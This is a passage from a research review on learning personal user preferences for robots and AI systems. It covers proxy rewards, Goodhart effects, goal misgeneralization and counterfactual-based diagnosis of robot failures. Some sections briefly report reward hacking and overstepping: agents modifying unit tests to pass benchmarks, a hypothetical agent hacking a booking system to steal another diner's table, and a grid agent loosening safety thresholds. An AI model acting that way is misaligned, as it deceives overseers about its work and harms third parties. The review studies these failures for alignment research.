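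In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) instead try to learn each user's own reward. Their model represents a user by a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that nobody observes directly. During training, a network called an encoder turns several comparisons made by the same person into a distribution over z. A second network uses z to score options and predict that person's choices. Training improves those predictions while penalising distributions over z that are far from a shared starting distribution. The only extra information the developers need is which comparisons came from the same person.

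A new user supplies a few comparisons, and the encoder estimates z without retraining. The robot's policy also takes z as an input, so one policy can behave differently for different owners. In the mug example, a single comparison between the glass vessel and nothing would separate the two groups completely, but comparing the ceramic mug with nothing would be useless because everyone answers the same way. Poddar and colleagues use the model's uncertainty about z to choose informative comparisons, and report that this substantially reduces the number a new user has to answer.

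The method was tested in three simulated robotics environments and on two language tasks, with a reported 10–25% improvement over existing approaches on the language tasks. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) later adapted it for general preference data. According to the paper, the adapted version also takes several labelled pairs from a user's earlier interactions as input.

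Personal scores still do not show how strongly people feel. Poddar and colleagues note that a comparison gives information about the difference between two scores but not about their overall scale, so one user's learned rewards can be many times larger than another's. They had to bound the scores to keep this from disrupting policy training, but the bounded scores are no better a guide to which user would be more disappointed.

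*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses a simpler division between what users share and what is personal. Each user i has the reward

rᵢ(τ) = ψ(φ(τ)) · θᵢ

where τ is a piece of behaviour, φ turns it into numerical features, and ψ is a transformation of those features that all users share. Only the weights θᵢ belong to the individual. If ψ outputs "mug-shaped" and "glass", the two kinds of owner from the start of this report have the weights (1, 0) and (1, −1). If ψ discards the information about glass, no choice of personal weights can bring it back.

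Both approaches therefore depend on the people who supplied the original data. If none of them ever judged a glass vessel, we cannot infer how a new owner classifies one from that owner's answers about other things. Even if some of them did, a preference about distance from the stove may not predict a preference about glass. A small group of annotators can also miss whole ways of using a word. In their first experiment, Marti and colleagues found at most 19 groups per word, but their estimates for the whole population reached 50 when they used a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species.

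### Photographs and reasons

A robot may not need to learn what a word means to its owner if the owner has particular objects in mind. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) ask the owner for about five photographs of each personal object. Their method works without retraining the vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input.

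When the owner says "bring my cup", an object detector finds everything in view that looks like a cup. An image encoder compares these candidates with the photographs, and each photograph counts as one vote for the candidate it most resembles. The software tints the candidate with the most votes in the camera image, say red, and changes the instruction to "bring the red cup". It then tracks the object so that the tint stays on it while the arm moves.

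Lee and colleagues tested the method on two simulated benchmarks and on a real robot arm, which attempted eight tasks over 160 trials. The method completed more tasks and handled the correct object more often than both the unmodified policies and a method that learns a new word for each object. When the researchers removed either the tint or the new instruction, the policy chose among similar objects essentially at random.

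If an owner's mugs are all ceramic, photographs of them could settle whether glass counts without anyone having to ask. But the photographs identify particular objects, not the limits of a category. If the owner's cup is in the dishwasher and a guest's cup is on the table, the voting rule will pick the guest's, because it always selects one of the candidates it finds. The photographs cannot show whether the owner would accept a substitute or would rather have nothing.

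A user's reasons can cover more cases than photographs of particular objects. In the study with older adults, Patel and Chernova built a system that predicts whether the robot should do a chore now, do it later, remind the user or leave it alone. The user gives feedback on some chores and may explain it, for example by saying an object is fragile or a task is mundane. The system turns these explanations into concepts, and GPT-4 rates how well each concept fits each part of a new chore. A smaller model, trained only on that user's feedback, uses these ratings to make the prediction. Its training also pushes it to give more weight to concepts the user named.

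With 40 pieces of feedback from a user, the system was 16% more accurate than GPT-4 and 54% more accurate than a rule-based system. Forty is about half the number of chores each participant discussed, which is a lot to ask of a new owner. Writing explicit rules would be more work, though, because participants would have needed an average of 76.5 rules per 100 scenarios.

Explanations can also show which feature a user cares about when two features always occur together, such as the colour and material of the white ceramic mugs in the factory. The remark "I like ceramic" is enough, but only if the owner knows the reason for the preference and thinks to mention it. Patel and Chernova's system decides who should do a chore and when, so it would need different outputs to choose between mugs.

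### Limits that apply to everyone

Adapting to users can also be dangerous, because some people want things that a robot should not do. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". But Poddar and colleagues object that current systems rely on values chosen by a small set of AI researchers, who cannot represent the range of people the systems serve.

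Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply most strongly to different decisions. If the robot misjudges which vessel counts as a mug, its owner bears nearly all the consequences, so there is little reason to overrule the owner. A fire affects other people. One of Patel and Chernova's participants said the robot should never operate the stove because of the fire risk, while another wanted it to pour oil into a pan for cooking. A manufacturer can leave the pouring to personal preference and still refuse to let any owner switch off the robot's fire precautions.

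The simplest way to combine shared limits with a personal reward is for the designers to define a set of permitted actions that is the same for everyone, and to use the personal reward only to rank the actions inside it. The chatbot results show the risk of blending the two into one score. The ordinary reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful reply higher for 3.7% of the jailbreak prompts, against 25.1% for the one trained on the combined data. But the harmlessness model was only 49.5% accurate on helpfulness, about chance, so it could be used to rule out replies but not to choose among the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention training separate models and combining them explicitly, but point out that developers can do this only if they know which criterion lay behind each comparison.

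Someone still has to decide where the limits lie. If they were learned from pooled comparisons, they would again depend on which alternatives people saw, and people would again have an incentive to misreport. Designers who set the limits themselves can state them openly, but people may understand the wording differently. Marti and colleagues recall that the US Supreme Court had to rule on whether a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, and decided by the ordinary meaning of the word. A court can settle such a dispute after it arises, but the question must be settled before a robot acts. A rule against leaving cups near a toddler would depend on what counts as a cup, while a rule against leaving breakable objects within a metre of the child would cover the glass vessel whatever its owner calls it.

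## How much harm does an omitted preference do?

A rule about breakable objects protects the toddler only because somebody thought of it. A preference that the designers and the user leave out may do a little harm or a lot. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an omission leaves the user worse off than before the robot started.

In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always wants more of each, but physical limits prevent all of them from being high at once. The designers give the robot a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the full reward but depends on only J of the features, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through physically possible states, and pushes the proxy towards the highest value it can reach.

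### Speed without care

Suppose a robot divides a budget of 10 between speed s and care c, and the user's full reward is

U = ln s + ln c

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of speed or care is worth less than the one before. The robot starts out slow and careful, and its proxy rewards only speed.

| Speed s | Care c | Full reward U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
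| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first the user gains from the proxy, until speed and care get equal shares of the budget. After that, the loss in care outweighs each gain in speed. Cutting care from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.09 to speed but lowers the full reward by about 2.3. Every further tenfold cut lowers it by roughly the same amount, so the full reward falls without limit as care approaches 0. The proxy neither rewards nor penalizes care, but the robot still cuts it because care uses budget that could go to speed.

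### Why the full reward keeps falling

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every omitted feature has its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the robot could still increase the proxy by lowering an omitted feature slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. This need not be bad for the user, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable.

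Their main theorem gives conditions under which the omission is bad. In the example, the states with a full reward of at least 0 are those where s × c is at least 1, and the fastest of them has a speed of about 9.90. The robot can still go faster by giving up more care, so if it keeps pushing speed towards 10, the full reward must eventually fall below 0. The same argument works for −10 or any other level.

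The general proof requires the possible states worth at least the chosen level to form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. The proxy then has a highest value within the set, and the robot can beat that value only by leaving the set. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall low enough. The speed example fits if the features are ln s and ln c, since both can fall without limit.

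Under these conditions, choosing better proxy features or a different optimisation method doesn't help as long as at least one feature is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. In their calculation, optimising a proxy built on any two of these eventually leaves the designer worse off than at the start. The calculation uses invented functions, so it doesn't estimate the harm done by any real platform.

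### When an omission is harmless

The result depends on diminishing returns. If the full reward were s + c, spending the whole budget on speed would give 10, the same as an even split, and the user would lose nothing. Compactness fails here, because speed could in principle rise without limit while care fell by the same amount, keeping the total at 10.

The damage is limited when the omitted feature has a minimum value. If the robot could not reduce care below 1, the full reward would end at 2.20, where it started. Many household preferences have such a minimum. In the toy version of the mug example, bringing a glass vessel to an owner who excludes glass scored 0, the same as bringing nothing, so the harm was limited to a wasted trip.

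The omitted feature may improve along with the rewarded one. Clearing clutter from a corridor could make a robot both faster and less likely to spill. A reward for speed alone would raise both terms of U if care always equalled half of speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out by assuming that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources for a rewarded one.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. It represents stronger optimisation by raising a threshold m and looking only at cases where M exceeds it. If G and ξ follow bell curves and G varies more, the average of G in those cases keeps rising with m. If G has variance 4, ξ has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, that average is about 0.8m when m is large.

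In the other example, extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The average value of the goal then falls to its minimum as m grows. An imperfect proxy can therefore remain useful under heavy optimisation if its highest scores come mainly from high values of the goal. Omitting a preference is most dangerous when sacrificing it is the easiest way to reach the highest scores.

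### Stopping early

Even a bad proxy can be useful if it is optimised only weakly. In the speed example, a robot that stopped at the even split would do exactly what the user wanted. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski (2023) found that optimising an imperfect proxy past a critical point often lowers the true reward in a wide range of environments. The paper also derives a stopping rule that provably avoids this decline.

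But the right place to stop depends on the omitted preference. Suppose the full reward is ln s + w ln c, where w is how much the user values care relative to speed. The best speed is then 10/(1 + w), which is 8 for a user with w = 0.25 and 2 for a user with w = 4. Stopping every robot at 2 would protect the second user but make the robot slower than the first user wants.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study very capable agents whose rewards score only outcomes. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold that an agent acting without any knowledge of the world would meet. Under their assumptions, an agent that fully optimises a fixed proxy can avoid catastrophe only if

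information in the proxy about the full reward ≥ D / p

Here p is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the performance of an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal.

The size of this requirement depends on the inputs. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the arbitrary goal yields 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designers need to supply at least 2.3 million bits, which is just under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they expect D to be far larger, and suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. They also assume that knowing the value of one outcome, or one cluster of similar outcomes, doesn't help predict the value of the others. Household preferences are more predictable,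 since someone who wants glass kept away from a toddler probably wants knives kept away too.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can supply, some combination of a proxy and weak enough optimisation does better than the best policy chosen with no information, provided that the policies that look equally promising without information would not all turn out equally well. The result does not show how to find that combination.

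An error in the reward sometimes has little effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient, a training method that makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. In their simplified model, a wrong score for an output the system rarely produces has almost no effect over a limited period of training. An error can even help, because scoring a mediocre output too low can keep the system from getting stuck on it.

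By analogy, a proxy that is wrong about glass may do little damage in a factory where the robot rarely picks up glass. But training there doesn't prepare the robot for a home full of it.

### Holding things still and asking again

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies from their model. One is to prevent the robot from changing anything that the proxy omits. If care stays fixed and the proxy scores speed as the user would, any gain in the proxy is a gain in the full reward. A robot that starts with s = 1, c = 5 and 4 units unspent can then safely raise its speed to 5. A robot that starts with s = 1 and c = 9 can't raise its speed, because the whole budget is in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of features.

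The other remedy is for the person to review the robot's work at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against a worst-case robot, which could destroy a huge amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot does not waste resources, so that whatever it takes from omitted features goes to rewarded ones.

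The person should then reward the J features with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility per unit of resource spent on a feature. In the speed example, the sensitivities are 1/s for speed and 1/c for care. They start at 1 and 0.11, so rewarding speed helps. At the even split both are 0.2, so the person should stop the robot. Choosing features this way guarantees improvement only near the state for which the person chose the proxy, so the robot must change the world only a little between reviews.

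Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. At each review, the person rewards the most and least sensitive features together while the robot keeps everything else fixed. This process converges on the best possible state if the full reward has diminishing returns and the limits on resources are suitably shaped.

All of this requires the person to know which features matter most at the moment. The pilot study by Peng and colleagues suggests that this is the hard part when preferences are hidden. A review helps only if the robot's behaviour makes the omission visible.

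### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also ignore what the user wants even when its reward omits nothing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gave the first experimental demonstration of this, using an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. But the coin was always in the same place during training, so running right worked just as well.

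When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. They also made the end wall permeable to check whether the agent was heading for the wall. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

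The failure became much rarer when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, later analysed why such levels may still be too rare. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Suppose total rewards range from 0 to 1 and training can stop within 0.01 of the best average. If the cheese is elsewhere in at most 1% of levels, training can stop with a mouse that always runs to the corner. If that mouse then enters mazes where the cheese is elsewhere 90% of the time, and it loses more than 0.8 in reward with each mistake, its average loss will exceed 0.72.

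The theorem shows that standard training allows such a policy, but not that it will produce one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that keeps choosing levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. A policy that gets within 0.01 of the best result on this objective is also within 0.01 of optimal on any mix of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this type led to less misgeneralisation than standard training but did not always prevent it.

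This remedy requires a correct reward in every level the adversary can choose, so it would not reveal the mug owner's hidden preference. If the factory reward counts glass vessels as mugs, a robot that delivers one receives the full reward, and the adversary has no reason to choose that scene.

Later training may not fully correct a goal that a system has already learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with one target object followed by another. They then let each agent choose between pairs of objects in 276 test environments. Agents continued to value features of their first target after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued the second target's new feature much less than they would have otherwise.

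Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. But in a maze experiment from the CoinRun study, an agent trained to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Which feature has more influence therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. These are toy environments, but the results are a reason to test a corrected robot in new scenes rather than assume that the latest training replaced the old goal.

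### Agents that go beyond the request

Software agents can take more kinds of action than a maze agent, so a short request leaves more unsaid. Dragan (2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a hypothetical example in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. A user asks for a table at a full restaurant without mentioning other diners, and the agent hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed booking and gives a thumbs up, which rewards the agent for taking another diner's table.

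Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages in their example are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. This reduces the number of outages but risks a catastrophic blackout.

Marklund and colleagues compare part of this scenario to 2026 reports of agents that modified unit tests, the small checks programmers use to verify code, to improve their benchmark results. If the instructions asked only for passing tests, such an agent did what it was asked but violated the user's obvious wish for working code. If they told it to leave the tests alone, it disobeyed an explicit instruction. They also note that most examples of exploited rewards in earlier research were benign, so neither hypothetical case is evidence of how often serious harm occurs.

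According to Dragan, such failures are no longer mainly due to a lack of common sense. She used to worry that a robot told to clean up a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards because it had no information that anyone cared about it. By 2024, Google's Gemini model could infer that the owner probably cared. Dragan now worried that developers could not reliably turn this information into the goal that training optimises. She said that asking the model directly was promising, but that its answers could change with the wording of the question. In her example, a model's answer was against giving people fake happiness when the prompt asked for yes or no and an explanation, but in favour when the prompt asked only for yes or no.

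## Can a user find the hidden preference by comparing a failed run with a successful one?

When the robot in the mug story crashes, its owner doesn't know whether the cause was the mug's material, its position, or the coffee table in the way. Peng (2023), in the MIT master's thesis *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, distinguishes two kinds of error behind such failures. The robot may have inferred the wrong reward, or it may not know which actions would earn the right one. The owner can't tell which error occurred just by watching the crash.

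The thesis develops a method called Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation, which Peng and colleagues published later in 2023. The method shows the owner a counterfactual demonstration, a second run in which the same robot succeeds because one thing in the scene is different. For example, it might show what the policy would have done if the mug had been ceramic. Once the owner has compared the two runs and seen what caused the failure, the system can ask whether that feature should matter.

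### From a crash to a retrained robot

The robot first attempts the task while the owner watches. Only the owner knows the full reward, so the owner decides whether the run failed. If it did, the owner demonstrates the task once in the same scene.

The system then looks for a change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the owner did. One piece of software turns the camera image into a list of objects and their features, and another turns an altered list back into an image. An edit can change a feature, remove an object or add one. After each edit, the system runs the unchanged policy in the new scene and compares its actions with the demonstration. The aim is to find the smallest edit that makes them match:

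minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(c)ᵢⱼ]
subject to |aₜ − hₜ| < ε at every step t

Here s is the starting scene in which the robot failed, and c is an edited version of it. Φ(s)ᵢⱼ is the value of feature j of object i, such as "glass" for the material of the mug. 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the first line counts the changed features. In the second line, aₜ is the policy's action at step t in the edited scene, hₜ is the owner's action at the same step, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

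Suppose the owner accepts glass mugs and demonstrates picking this one up. The search might then go like this:

| Edit to the scene | Features changed | What the policy does | Matches the demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Crashes | No |
| Make the coffee table white | 1 | Crashes | No |
| Make the mug ceramic | 1 | Picks up the mug | Yes |
| Make the mug ceramic and the coffee table white | 2 | Picks up the mug | Yes |

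The system selects the ceramic mug because it is the smallest edit that works. Making the mug metal might work equally well, but that tie is harmless because both edits change the material. A tie between different features would be a problem. If the policy failed because a transparent object barely showed up in the camera image, tinting the glass white might also work, and the system could not tell from one demonstration whether material or colour caused the failure. Peng and colleagues therefore show the owner both runs and the edited feature, and ask the owner to check the diagnosis.

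The system then asks the owner whether the mug's material should affect what the robot does. If the owner says no, the system copies the demonstration once for every material on its list, changing the mug in the images but keeping the owner's actions. This is a form of data augmentation, which makes new training examples by altering existing ones. The system then fine-tunes the policy on the original demonstration and all the copies. If the owner says yes, or if no edit produced a match, it fine-tunes on the original demonstration alone. The process repeats if the robot fails again.

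The copies save the owner a lot of work. "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs," Peng said in *A faster way to teach a robot*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department.

### The owner who calls it a cup

The method is less suited to an owner who thinks of the glass vessel as a cup. In the demonstration, this owner would walk past the vessel and take a ceramic mug from a shelf. Making the vessel ceramic would not reproduce the demonstration, because the policy would then pick up the vessel. Removing the vessel might, if the policy then went to the shelf. The system would therefore ask about whether the vessel is present, not what it is made of.

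This owner should answer that the vessel matters, because the robot should ignore it only if it is glass. The owner would naturally say that it doesn't matter, since the robot is supposed to ignore it, but the system would then make copies with other versions of the vessel and the same actions. A copy with a ceramic mug in the vessel's place would teach the robot to walk past a mug it should have taken. Peng and colleagues also distinguished between ignoring any object and ignoring only one kind. In their experiments, they treated a new object as irrelevant if the goal was to "ignore the distractor", but as relevant if the goal was to "ignore the *red* distractor".

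Even with the right answer, this owner gets less help than the one who accepts glass. The method can use a tolerance to turn one demonstration into many, but it has no step that generates scenes in which the robot should leave glass alone, so a restriction adds nothing to the demonstration.

The search also finds only features that the policy responds to. If the designers have trained the robot to handle glass exactly like ceramic, it delivers the vessel whatever it is made of, so changing the material can't show the owner why the robot brought the wrong object.

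### Whether people can spot the cause

Peng and colleagues tested the method in three simulated domains:

| Domain | Task | Features the editor could change |
|---|---|---|
| 2D Navigation | Move to a goal within 20 steps | Colour (4 main options) |
| Minigrid | Pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 35 steps | Colour (4 main options) |
| VIMA | Use a robot arm to put an object on a target | Shape (29 options) and colour (81 options) |

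They changed an object's features, added a new object, or made a change outside the editor's list, such as moving the goal. In the last case, the correct answer was that none of the listed features had caused the failure.

In the pilot study described at the start of this report, none of the five participants beat chance without a counterfactual. The main study had 20 participants, aged 18 to 35, who came to MIT in person. Only 10% had worked with machine learning. Each completed 12 tasks, six of them in VIMA, for a total of 240 responses.

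In the baseline condition, participants watched the failed run, said what they thought had caused the failure, and judged whether that feature should matter for the goal they had been given. In the other condition, they answered the same questions after seeing a counterfactual demonstration. An answer about a changed object counted as correct only if the participant named both the object and the feature.

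Participants were significantly more accurate with counterfactuals in all three domains (p < 0.001). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most possible explanations for a failure. That makes sense, because someone who sees only the failed run has to consider all of them, while someone who also sees the counterfactual can narrow them to one.

However, the paper doesn't make clear who took part in which condition. It describes a between-subject study, in which different people see different conditions, and refers to a baseline group and an experimental group. But in the procedure it describes, participants first answer without a counterfactual, "next" see one, and then answer again. If the same people answered in both conditions, some of the improvement could come from seeing the task a second time. The total of 240 responses doesn't resolve this, because it is just 20 people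 times 12 tasks.

The p-values are also probably too small under either design, because a standard chi-squared test treats every answer as independent. Each person gave several answers, and someone who is good at one task is likely to be good at others. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, since spotting the one difference between two scenes is much easier than guessing why a robot crashed.

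The system may not find such clear counterfactuals in someone's home. The study's demonstrations came from an oracle, a stand-in that always behaved as desired. A real owner might hesitate, take a detour or grip the mug at an odd angle. The formula compares actions step by step, so a good demonstration could fail to match anything the policy does. Raising ε would allow for clumsiness but also accept wrong edits. Peng and colleagues note that other distance measures could compare whole runs, which might help with differences in timing.

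### From better answers to better policies

To find out whether more accurate answers would improve the robot, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned policies on augmented demonstrations. They compared four ways of choosing which feature to vary in the copies:

- at random, without any human feedback;
- with the accuracy of people who saw only the failed run;
- with the accuracy of people who saw a counterfactual;
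- with perfect accuracy.

Each policy was then tested on ten tasks drawn from the user's reward. More accurate feedback led to better performance with the same number of demonstrations.

This supports the claim that varying the right feature helps. But instead of using each participant's answer, Peng and colleagues varied the correct feature as often as the group had identified it, and a random one the rest of the time. Judging by the pilot study, real mistakes are unlikely to be random. If many people make the same mistake, a robot could perform worse than this simulation suggests.

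The comparison also covered only tasks in which the changed feature should not matter, so it measured how well the method teaches a robot to tolerate differences but did not test whether the fine-tuned robot would respect a restriction.

### When a user wrongly says that a feature doesn't matter

The best evidence on restrictions is the result from the start of this report. Participants rejected 79% of the counterfactuals that changed a relevant feature, such as swapping red for blue, and failed to reject the other 21%.

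If the system took such an answer as permission to vary the colour, it would copy the demonstration for every colour on its list. In VIMA, one demonstration with a blue object could become 81 demonstrations, 80 of which showed the robot handling an object of a colour the user didn't want. *CIVIL* (2025), which describes a method for teaching robots from camera images, says more generally that augmenting training images with varied colours can confuse a robot whose user wants objects of a specific colour.

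The mistake could also be hard to notice. After fine-tuning, the robot would correctly pick up the blue object in the scene where it had failed, so the user would have no failure to report and the process would stop. The robot might choose a red object weeks later, when one was closer.

The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often this would happen in homes. The feature mattered in about a third of the tasks, so the figure is based on about 80 answers if all 20 people saw counterfactuals, or 40 if only half did. (63 out of 80 is 79% after rounding, while no whole number out of 40 is, which suggests that everyone saw them, unless the researchers averaged the domains separately.)

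Some of the errors may have come from misreading or losing track of the assigned goal, which would be less likely with a person's own wishes. But an owner who had never thought about glass mugs would have no written goal to check the counterfactual against. Real error rates could therefore be higher or lower.

The form of the question creates another risk, because the method can accept only one value of a feature or all of them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a user might accept blue and green but not red. Someone who has only compared a glass mug with a ceramic one could reasonably say that material doesn't matter, without realising that the copies would include paper cups.

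### The list of features and the image editor

The method needs a suitable list of features before the failure occurs. If material is not on the list, the system cannot produce a ceramic version of the mug and will never ask the owner about it. Peng and colleagues assume only that the list includes some of the features that affect the robot's behaviour, but the hidden preference may depend on a missing one.

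Some failures also depend on small physical details that an owner would struggle to judge. In one simulated example from *WorldFailBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting robot failures, moving a cup 24 cm from its original position instead of 20 cm reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. An editor that can change only colours and shapes would not find the cause. Allowing it to change positions too might reveal it, but would give the editor many more edits to try.

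The search is already large. In VIMA, a scene with four objects allows 432 changes to a single shape or colour, and about 79,000 combinations of two such changes. Every candidate must be turned into a scene and run through the policy. Peng and colleagues try every option, though they save time by first checking whether an object's presence affects the behaviour, and by using privileged information about the order of the objects. They suggest that a smoother version of the problem, or a model trained on similar tasks, could guide the search.

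An editor for real kitchens would be harder to build than one for a simulator. Peng and colleagues were encouraged by progress in image editing. According to MIT EECS, they hoped to test the method on real robots and generate the new data faster. But *Guardian* (2025), a paper on training models to detect failures in robot manipulation, still described image-editing models as too unreliable at depicting physics to produce altered robot runs.

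*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) gives some idea of how often each part of such a system might fail. A vision-language model proposes features of a tool that might explain why it works, and an editor changes them to test whether they do. The model missed about 4% of the relevant features, which later steps cannot recover, and the editor could not carry out about 14% of the proposed changes. Personal preferences are likely to be harder to guess than the relevant features of a tool, which follow from physics.

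A world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions, might eventually replace the hand-built simulator. It would need to predict when a particular policy fails. *WorldFailBench* compared the failures predicted by seven world models with those in a robot simulator across five policies. The models' average correlations with the simulator were between −0.10 and 0.40, while the simulator's results had a correlation of 0.81 with each other. A counterfactual from one of these models could easily show the owner a success that would not have happened.

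Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) use neither the fixed list nor the editor in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. They start from a user's demonstration and a reward function that may lack an important feature. They compute the best run under that reward and give it, along with the demonstration, to a language model, which names one feature that explains the difference and writes code to measure it. The system then learns new weights and repeats this until its runs are close enough to the demonstration.

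Some of the baselines prompted the language model for features without showing it the two runs, so they also test whether the comparison is useful. In simulations where a robot arm had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, the method scored 0.90 out of a best possible 1 in scenes with new goal positions. The better of these baselines scored 0.63. But when the arm had to keep away from a person, the scores were 0.66 and 0.67, so the comparison made no real difference.

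Removing the fixed list also removed the user's judgement. In the simulations, the system stopped when its run was close to the demonstration as measured by the true features, which nobody would know in a real home. No person checked whether they cared about the feature the language model named.

### Waiting for a failure

Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation starts only after a user notices a failure, so it can correct a robot in someone's home but cannot screen one before release. That may be acceptable when the failure is a wasted trip to the kitchen, but not when the first sign of a missing preference is broken glass next to a toddler.

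Software could notice some failures sooner than a person would. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break a policy's internal activity into separate features and learn how these behave in successful and failed runs. Changes in the features help detect a failure while the robot is still moving, and help explain it. They tested the method in simulation and on a physical robot. But it learns from runs already labelled as successes or failures. If the designers count every delivered glass vessel as a success, the robot's internal activity during such a delivery would give no reason to raise an alarm.

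Other methods make it easier for the user to explain what was wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to add a missing feature, generalise an existing one or remove one that doesn't matter. An owner who said "glass ones don't count" could add an object's material to the features the robot considers. The method learned the desired behaviour with several kinds of faulty feature sets, but the study in which users corrected the robot as it worked took place in simulation. The user still has to recognise the problem and put it into words.

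*CIVIL* collects explanations earlier, by having people convey the reasons for their actions while they demonstrate the task. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also collects reasons before anything goes wrong, but uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. A user chooses between two options and says which features mattered. The system treats the features the user didn't mention as irrelevant, so it makes new comparisons by swapping those features' values and keeping the user's choice.

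The researchers considered two versions of this assumption. Suppose an owner prefers a wide ceramic mug to a narrow steel one and mentions only the width. In the cautious version, material is irrelevant only for this pair, so the system can swap ceramic and steel. In the broader version, material never matters, so the system can also add glass. The researchers chose the cautious version, which produces fewer examples but avoids drawing a conclusion about glass from a choice that did not involve it.

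In a test of the method, 36 people compared imaginary mushrooms with six features. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described the important features. With the same number of comparisons, the third group's answers produced more accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. Its members did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than those who only made choices, but with 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

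As in the earlier study, the participants were not expressing their own preferences. The researchers taught them to read a reward function and asked them to choose according to it, so they were shown which features mattered. Without such a reminder, people may leave out relevant features, as three of the five did in the pilot study. If a system treated unmentioned features as unimportant, it would train the robot to ignore the ones people had forgotten to mention.

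## Can the teaching data reveal what the teacher neglected?

People can forget a feature when demonstrating a task as well as when describing it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot later keeps the cup upright but carries it uncomfortably close to the laptop.

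Suppose three demonstrations pass the laptop at 10, 35 and 60 cm. The teacher may not care about the laptop, or may care about it but have been busy watching the cup. Standard reward learning assumes the first explanation, because it treats inconsistent behaviour as evidence of a low weight. The distance is ambiguous here even though it varies a lot, whereas material in the mug factory was ambiguous because it never varied.

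### Attention and weight

The usual model of human error has a single number, β, for how reliably a person pursues the whole reward. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, so the probability of a demonstration τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(τ))

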